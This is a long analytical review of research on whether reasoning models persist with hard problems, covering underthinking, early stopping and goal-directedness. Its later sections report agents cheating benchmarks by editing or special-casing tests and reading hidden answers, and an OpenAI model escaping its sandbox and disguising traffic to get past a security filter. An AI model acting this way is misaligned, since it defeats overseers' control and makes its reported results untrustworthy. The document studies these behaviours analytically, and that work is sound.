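A model can abandon an approach before exploring it enough to tell whether it works. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, using another language model to split each response wherever the reasoning changed approach, often at the word "alternatively". On AIME 2024, wrong responses were on average about three times as long as right ones and switched approach about five times as often.

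That alone proves little, because a model stops once it finds the answer and otherwise has both the time and a reason to try something else. So Wang and colleagues also had two language models read each abandoned line of reasoning alongside the correct answer and judge whether it could lead there. In over 70% of wrong responses, at least one judge was fully confident in at least one line.

Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after the first good line:

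ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response *i* in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first good line of reasoning. A response with no good line scores zero. In one example, QwQ began a workable approach to a problem about two ellipses in its first 411 tokens, then wrote 7,270 more, moved through 24 other lines of reasoning and guessed. That response scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. QwQ did worse on AIME 2024, averaging 65% to R1's 37%, but R1 did slightly worse on the hardest MATH problems.

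Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 90 lines with known outcomes, and the judges approved 18% of the bad ones. If a response contains six bad lines and no good ones, and the judges' mistakes are independent, there is a 70% chance that they will approve at least one line. Many wrong responses contain more than six lines, so the judges' errors alone could produce the 70% figure.

Making the model stay with its current line is a better test. Wang and colleagues cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" about twentyfold during the first 600 tokens of each line. (GPQA Diamond, in the table, is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

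| Model and problems | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

QwQ's gain on AIME suggests that it had been abandoning some useful lines of reasoning, although its largest gain came with its smallest cut in switching. R1's one-point gain, measured over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, could easily be chance. But R1 lost more than half of its switching words without becoming less accurate, so most of those switches probably weren't helping. Telling R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway hardly changed its behaviour. It still used 12.0 switching words per response, and its accuracy was 72.4%.

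The result on the third test is mixed. The models change their approach, and do so more in unsuccessful attempts. But if some of the abandoned approaches were sound, the models were reacting to doubt or difficulty in those cases rather than to failure.

Failed attempts are still often long in 2026. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on turning logic into a form that a computer can check. The median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. This supports only the first part of Wang and colleagues' finding, because it doesn't show that the failed attempts contained good ideas that the model dropped.

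### Stopping early on hard puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

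Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they wrote less near the point where they began to fail completely, even though most were still well below their length limits. This drop in reasoning length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment, partly because it limited the length of outputs. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which exceeds the models' 64,000-token limit. However, Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggests that the models stopped on their own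 before reaching the limit, and cites an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

Another criticism was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Their main result held, because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

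Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list the moves. They did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they would switch to writing a program on their own when listing moves failed, because Lawsen asked for one. The original prompt gave them little opportunity to switch, because it required a complete list of moves.

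Small slips may explain much of the loss of accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. But slips don't explain why the models wrote less. Hanoi moves are easy to check, so a model trying to finish the puzzle could have used its spare tokens to check them. On the largest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often stuck with an early wrong solution instead, which fails the third test.

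Outcome-only training may explain this pattern, if these models' developers used something like it. When every attempt at a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem, so it gets no direct training in how long to persist with problems far beyond its ability. It does learn from problems that it sometimes solves, where extra work can help. Training could easily produce effort that peaks at medium difficulty and falls on harder problems. A reward for a tidy response can also teach a model to stop and guess, as Ring-Zero's "context anxiety" showed. But a general disposition to reach the outcome should have carried over to larger versions of the same puzzle. On the fourth test, the drop in effort is therefore evidence against such a disposition in these models, although the demand for long lists weakens that evidence.

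### Effort in 2026

Some newer models also write less on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted maths problems into four difficulty levels. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 79,100 to 54,800.

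These figures probably exaggerate the change. At the easiest level, the models solve some problems fairly quickly, so the failures may be unusually long attempts. Correct solutions are rare from level 1 upwards, which makes levels 1 and 3 a fairer comparison:

| Model | Average tokens at level 1 | Average tokens at level 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63,500 | 54,800 | −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67,900 | 59,400 | −13% |
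| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24,300 | 19,900 | −18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53,700 | 64,100 | +19% |

The decline in effort still occurs, but it is modest and not universal. The models switched strategy more often per thousand tokens as the problems got harder. The paper's simplest interpretation is that they abandon each line of reasoning sooner, which combines the two older findings of more switching and earlier stopping. This could also be reasonable behaviour, because a model may have fewer useful ideas to generate about a problem it doesn't understand.

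On some puzzles, newer models now succeed often enough that the question of whether they persist doesn't arise. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes without reasoning, 85 with low effort and 91 with medium effort. It solved 13 of the 16 mazes in the hard group at both low and medium effort, and GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort. Claude models solved between 2 and 6 mazes in total at every setting. More reasoning helped a great deal when a model could already make progress but hardly helped otherwise.

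*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tests more directly whether models change course, by letting them move through spatial puzzles step by step. In earlier tests on these puzzles, people had spent up to 13 times as long on hard ones as on easy ones, while models barely increased their token use. In the step-by-step version, models wrote up to five times as many tokens as in the earlier tests, and up to ten times as many when they could also backtrack. But their paths became shorter, and the paper concludes that they used backtracking to prune their routes rather than explore alternatives.

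This counts against the models on the third test, because they could change course but seldom did so to try something new. But path length is an imperfect measure. If it counts only the final route, it would miss any branch a model explored and then abandoned.

### Continuing without hope

Suppose that the earlier rectangle problem gave the perimeter, 34, but not the diagonal. The area could then be anything up to 72.25, so the right response is to say that information is missing, which takes one sentence.

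*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models questions that lacked a premise needed to answer them. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens as they did on well-defined questions. They often noticed the gap early but didn't commit to that judgement. Instead, they repeatedly went back to the question and guessed at what the user had meant. Models without reasoning training wrote shorter responses and pointed out the gap quickly.

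Guessing what the user meant is a sensible second attempt, but returning to the same doubt for thousands of tokens fails the third test, since the model has found the obstacle and still doesn't act on it. This behaviour also does poorly on the fourth test. Maths training sets consist of problems with answers, so a missing premise is probably a new kind of obstacle for these models, and a habit of carrying on leads them to respond badly. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

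Lawsen claims that models in the River Crossing experiment lost marks for correctly recognising that puzzles were impossible. Recognising this would be a much better response to an unsolvable problem, but Lawsen's comment gives no example of a model doing it.

Unproductive reasoning still causes failures in at least one 2026 model. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, five models improved, four stayed about the same, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. In 91.9% of its failed rounds, it got caught in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps.

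Across the ten models, those that wrote more reasoning succeeded less often, with a correlation of about −0.7. But raising one model's effort helped more often than it hurt, and this is a better test of whether reasoning helps or harms than comparing different models.

### Systematic and scattered errors

When a long attempt fails, the model may have been heading consistently for the wrong outcome, or it may have lost its way. A single attempt can't show which. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

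Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and it approaches 1 as variance accounts for more of the error.

In a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where A is correct, each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The squared distance from the correct answer is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. A model that chooses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time has an average answer of (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Its total error is 60% of 2, or 1.20, which leaves 0.48 for variance. The error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, 0.48/1.20, or 0.40.

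| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but the third makes more varied mistakes and so scores higher. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different measure of distance for multiple-choice questions, but they report similar results with squared distance.)

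Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty explains part of this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. But when the models were given a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less scattered in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget improves backtracking and error correction.

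As in CLASHarness, a larger budget can therefore let a model correct more of its errors, but an unusually long attempt at the same budget often means the model is struggling.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more. Longer attempts would then have more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. This is a good objection for multiple-choice questions, but the programming results are harder to explain this way because programming tasks have no list of options.

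Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions, but the scatter stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, and that trend was noisy. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that the paper emphasised the cases in which larger models were less coherent. RobertM also argued that a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, and that this should not reassure anyone.

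Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would still be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued wouldn't be consistent between copies of the model or over time. The model in the last row of the table shows a problem with this reply. It chooses B every time it goes wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.90 because it usually gets the question right. A model that rarely pursued an unintended goal, but always the same one, could score just as high. The authors have since conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

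These results are weaker evidence about persistence than the debate suggests. A model can try hard for the right answer and still fail in many different ways. Scattered errors are therefore evidence against a model that reliably pursues some wrong outcome, at least on these tasks, but not against a disposition to reach the right one. The measure also doesn't record whether a model changed its method after a failure, so it can't settle the third test. Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in summer 2025, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

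### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that stops early may or may not be able to continue. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities toward a given goal. Suppose a model catches 80% of errors when its only job is to check sums, but 30% when checking sums is one step in a longer task. On their approach, the gap would count as a lack of goal-directedness because the model has shown that it can do the checking.

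In tests of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models on four tasks, most were not fully goal-directed. This is evidence against a simple version of the selection argument, in which a model trained to succeed does everything it can to succeed. But a long task also requires a model to keep track of what it has done and combine the parts, so a model that checks fewer sums in a long task may have lost track of them rather than tried less hard.

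The same method could clarify the Tower of Hanoi results. If a model can check any single move correctly, researchers could estimate how far it would get if it checked every move, and compare that with how far it gets. A large gap would suggest that the model had stopped early, or had never checked its moves, when it could have done better.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal. The researchers tested an agent in environments they altered in controlled ways, and used probes to look for information about the goal inside the model. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. But difficulty affected its behaviour, as did cues that looked like goals but were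 irrelevant to the task.

This comes closest to testing Soares's definition, which requires a system to reach the same outcome from varied starting points. The agent partly meets it, but a system that steered firmly toward its goal should have ignored the irrelevant cues. Changes of equal difficulty are also only a mild version of the fourth test, because they needn't involve any new kind of obstacle.

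## Agents that worked around obstacles

A model that uses tools can meet obstacles that don't arise in a maths problem, such as a server that doesn't respond or a file it has no permission to open. Developers call such a model an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so that it can act on them. Agents suit the fourth and fifth tests because the obstacle may be unlike anything in training and the way round it may break a rule. Since 2024, developers and outside testers have reported several agents that got past obstacles in ways nobody intended, but it is hard to tell whether a reward for correct answers taught them to do it.

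### A security exercise that failed to start

The best-known case comes from the system card that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI gave its models more than a hundred exercises from hacking competitions, where competitors break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. In one of o1-preview's attempts, a fault in OpenAI's test system stopped the target from starting, so nobody could have solved the exercise as designed.

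When the model failed to connect to the target, it looked for the reason and found that a second mistake in the setup gave it access to the software that ran the exercises. It briefly tried to work out why the target had failed. When it couldn't fix the problem, it started a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the hidden text.

This is a good example of changing means after failure, the third test. The model tried the intended route, then a repair that might have restored it, and only then the shortcut. Few of the maths transcripts discussed earlier show such a clear sequence.

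But this was a single attempt, and each version of the model made at least 1,200, because OpenAI allowed 12 at each exercise. OpenAI describes it as a noteworthy example and gives no count of similar attempts. The same models sometimes kept using their first strategy when it didn't work. Even with 12 attempts, the final o1-preview solved only 43.0% of the high-school exercises, 7.3% of the professional ones and none of the college ones.

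Unintended routes were also fairly common in these exercises. OpenAI notes that most of the solutions its models found to the professional exercises were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. In one case, the organisers expected an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. That shortcut doesn't suggest drive, so "a route the testers had not intended" can describe very different kinds of behaviour.

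OpenAI found that its o1 models revised their plans after a failure better than GPT-4o, an earlier model that it had not trained to reason at length. It says the o1 models' reasoning skills also contributed to more reward hacking on tasks that were underspecified or should have been impossible. This comparison bears more directly on training than any other in the card, but OpenAI gives no rates for either behaviour. A model that is better at hacking will also find more shortcuts even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

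### Did o1 want to succeed?

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also wrote that the case reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things to achieve them, such as money, computing power or access. In OpenAI's account, the model's goal proved impossible, so it gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

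Yudkowsky and Soares write that o1 "went hard" and "behaved as if it wanted to succeed", in a passage that the blogger cipher quotes and disputes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review Part 2*. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this tenacity as a property of "moves that win" rather than of a mind, which is a short version of the selection argument. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that such behaviour "comes automatically" from training on puzzles.

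That last claim goes beyond what OpenAI has published. If o1's training tasks included programming with tools, the model may have encountered plenty of broken software during training, which would have made this obstacle fairly familiar. The base model's training data presumably also included a lot of advice about servers that won't start. So we can't tell from this exercise whether persistence learned on puzzles carried over to computers.

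cipher prefers a simpler explanation, in which a well-engineered system made repeated attempts and got lucky with its surroundings. There was certainly luck in it, since the shortcut depended on OpenAI's second mistake. But luck doesn't explain why the model investigated the failed connection at all. cipher also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares really do mean that the model wanted to succeed, which passes over their behavioural definition of the word.

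A better objection from cipher is that people can still tell an AI to stop. Nobody told o1-preview to stop, and OpenAI reports no rule against the route it took. One commenter on the case pointed out that a hacking exercise might well require changing a piece of software and restarting it. On this deflationary reading, the model did the task it was set, which was to find the hidden text, and nothing in the record contradicts this. The exercise wasn't a trial of the fifth test. A single success is also weak evidence that the model wants things in Soares's sense.

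A stronger claim is that no equally simple version of o1 would keep trying and backtracking on hard questions but give up on a broken exercise, because the same general intelligence is behind both kinds of persistence. One critic replied that giving up is just another action an agent can choose, so developers could reward it in situations where people would prefer it. The critic expected this to reduce performance elsewhere only slightly. Researchers can measure whether an agent will give up when it has the option.

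### Tasks that only rule-breakers can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents a large set of tasks that can't be solved honestly. The tasks come from two existing collections, one of programming-contest problems and one of repairs to real software. Each task has a written description and tests, small programs that check whether the code returns the right results. The researchers had a language model alter the tests to contradict the description.

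In one contest problem, the model has to count certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count in one test is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A harsher variant keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so the same input has to produce both 2 and 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any model that passed must have broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheated.

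GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs when one value in the tests was altered and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On contest problems with one altered value, it cheated on only 2.9%. The simplest method was editing the tests. Some models left the tests alone, as instructed, but wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

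Part of the 76% may be honest misunderstanding. Bug descriptions are often incomplete, and a model could take an altered value as a clarification of what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original correct fix failed the altered tests, but the description may still not clearly rule out the altered behaviour. Contradictory tests are better evidence, because no reading of the description can satisfy both.

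The rates changed enormously with the instructions. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

| Tasks | Change | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | From loose to strict instructions | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% |
| Software repairs | From strict instructions alone to strict instructions with a way to stop | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The loosest instructions told the models to pass all the tests, so cheating was arguably a way to follow them. Both models still cheated on more than 85% of the problems when slightly better instructions left out that requirement. The strict instructions told them to stop if they found a flaw and not to shape the code to fit the tests.

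The option to end the task early matters even more for the question of persistence. In the main experiment, the models had to complete a fixed number of turns, with up to ten submissions and a report of failed tests after each one. A model could write that the tests were wrong, but it kept receiving reports of failure. When Zhong and colleagues let a model end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell by five-sixths and o3's by three-quarters. This supports the critic's view that giving up would be easy to encourage, at least for these two models. Claude Opus 4.1 had cheated on 50% of the same repairs, and its rate changed much less.

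If cheating were mainly a response to failure, it should become much more common when a model has more chances to fail. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating on the contradictory repairs only from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on a rejected submission. (A model with tools may have run the tests itself before submitting, so some of it could still have followed a failure.)

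### Did reasoning training cause the cheating?

*ImpossibleBench* offers only indirect evidence about training. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 cheated on about half of the contradictory repairs, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, cheated so rarely that the researchers had only 13 examples to classify. Editing a test takes little skill, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But OpenAI also trained these models at different times on different data, and these or other differences could contribute to it.

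The Claude models showed the opposite trend, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable. Developers can apparently counteract whatever makes capable models more likely to cheat.

The cheating rate also depends on both a model's inclination to cheat and its skill at cheating, because it counts only successful cheats. If two models each try to cheat on 60% of tasks, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, their rates are 54% and 30%. Zhong and colleagues found that, across all the models, more capable ones generally cheated more, which could partly be because they were better at it.

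Training can also produce cheating more directly, without a general persistence spreading from maths. Suppose a programming task used in training is impossible by mistake, and 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly while one passes by fooling the checker. GRPO reinforces an attempt most strongly when it is the only success in its group, so the only thing the model can learn from the broken task is to cheat.

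A model with this history might have learned only a narrow habit of making tests pass. That would fit Soares's suggestion that a system may pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. It would also fit the idea that the model has a kludge of narrow aims. But a general disposition to overcome obstacles would produce the same cheating on these tasks. Unless developers publish their training tasks, outsiders can't tell how often training rewarded cheating.

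### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

Rule-breaking has since become common enough to make a widely used measure of ability unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

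In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
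| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Since the longest tasks take a person about a day, the larger values are mostly extrapolation. METR also detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

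On several of the long tasks, every attempt METR collected involved cheating, so discarding those attempts left no data. The model may cheat mainly where honest work is hardest, as the selection argument would suggest, but long tasks may also have more exploitable bugs. METR doesn't report whether the model tried an honest method first. A model that starts by looking for the hidden answer is taking the easiest route rather than persisting through an obstacle, and an outcome-only reward would favour that just as much as persistence.

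METR cautions that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and the results in *ImpossibleBench* make this plausible. A measured cheating rate depends on the setup as well as the model.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because it thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. It also thinks a future model with far less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

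### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most direct report of a model persisting past a forbidden boundary. OpenAI designed the model, an unreleased general-purpose one that had disproved a conjecture in geometry, to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's agents work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Earlier models would stop at such a limit and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

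In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

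The user's instruction was explicit, and the sandbox was a second sign that the model should not post outside. Conflicting instructions therefore don't seem to explain this well, although the goal of a public submission came from text the model had been reading. The model spent an hour trying to get past the sandbox, which is much closer to the fifth test's standard than anything o1-preview did.

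Forgetting is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within their restrictions for longer. A model that has lost track of a restriction can break it without prioritizing the outcome over the user's wishes.

Forgetting explains the other main case less well. The model noticed that other systems had solved its problem and tried to retrieve their private solutions. When a security filter blocked it, the model disguised part of what it was sending to get past the filter. It stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so it clearly recognised the obstacle. This openness also differs from the patient deception in Cotra's story.

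OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained it further and added a monitor that can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring together, the absence of serious circumvention doesn't establish that the model itself had become easier to deter.

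The comparison with earlier models has a similar weakness. OpenAI says they were less persistent and also didn't find a way out. If they couldn't find one, they could only stop, so stopping may not show that they were less persistent. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it observed or give a figure for "often".

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

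### Finding the cause

All these agents were trained on far more than a reward for correct answers. OpenAI trained the o1 models to refuse harmful requests, and later used supervised training on examples of conflicting instructions to teach o1 to follow the one with higher priority. The version in the security exercise had not yet received the additional safety training for launch, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its reinforcement learning rewarded. Developers and testers also tend to write about incidents because they are striking. Without a count of how often agents met an obstacle and stopped, nobody can calculate from these reports how frequently agents work around obstacles.

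A controlled experiment could do better. It would start with one open base model that is large enough to use tools, and teach it the basics of tool use from examples that contain no workarounds. The researchers would then train copies of it in different ways:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None |
| Maths | Reinforcement learning on maths and logic, with a reward for correct answers |
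| Random | The same problems, with rewards assigned by chance |
| Sound tools | Reinforcement learning on tool tasks with checkers that can't be fooled |
| Faulty tools | The same tool tasks, with some checkers that can be fooled |

Every copy would then attempt the same new tasks, in which a tool breaks partway through. The instructions would allow another route to the answer in one version and forbid it in a second. In a third, the user would tell the model to stop just as the tool fails. The researchers should count attempts to take the other route as well as successes, and confirm beforehand that every copy can follow that route when asked, so that they don't end up measuring skill again. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 trials per copy, and each kind of training needs several runs because random rewards alone can change a model a great deal.

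If the maths copy took the permitted route more often than the random copy, rewarding correct answers would have produced persistence that carries over to new obstacles. If it also took the forbidden route more often, or continued after the user told it to stop, Christiano's distinction between solving problems and wanting outcomes would look much less reassuring. If only the copy with faulty checkers broke the rules, the most likely cause would be that its training rewarded cheating, which developers can reduce by fixing their training tasks.
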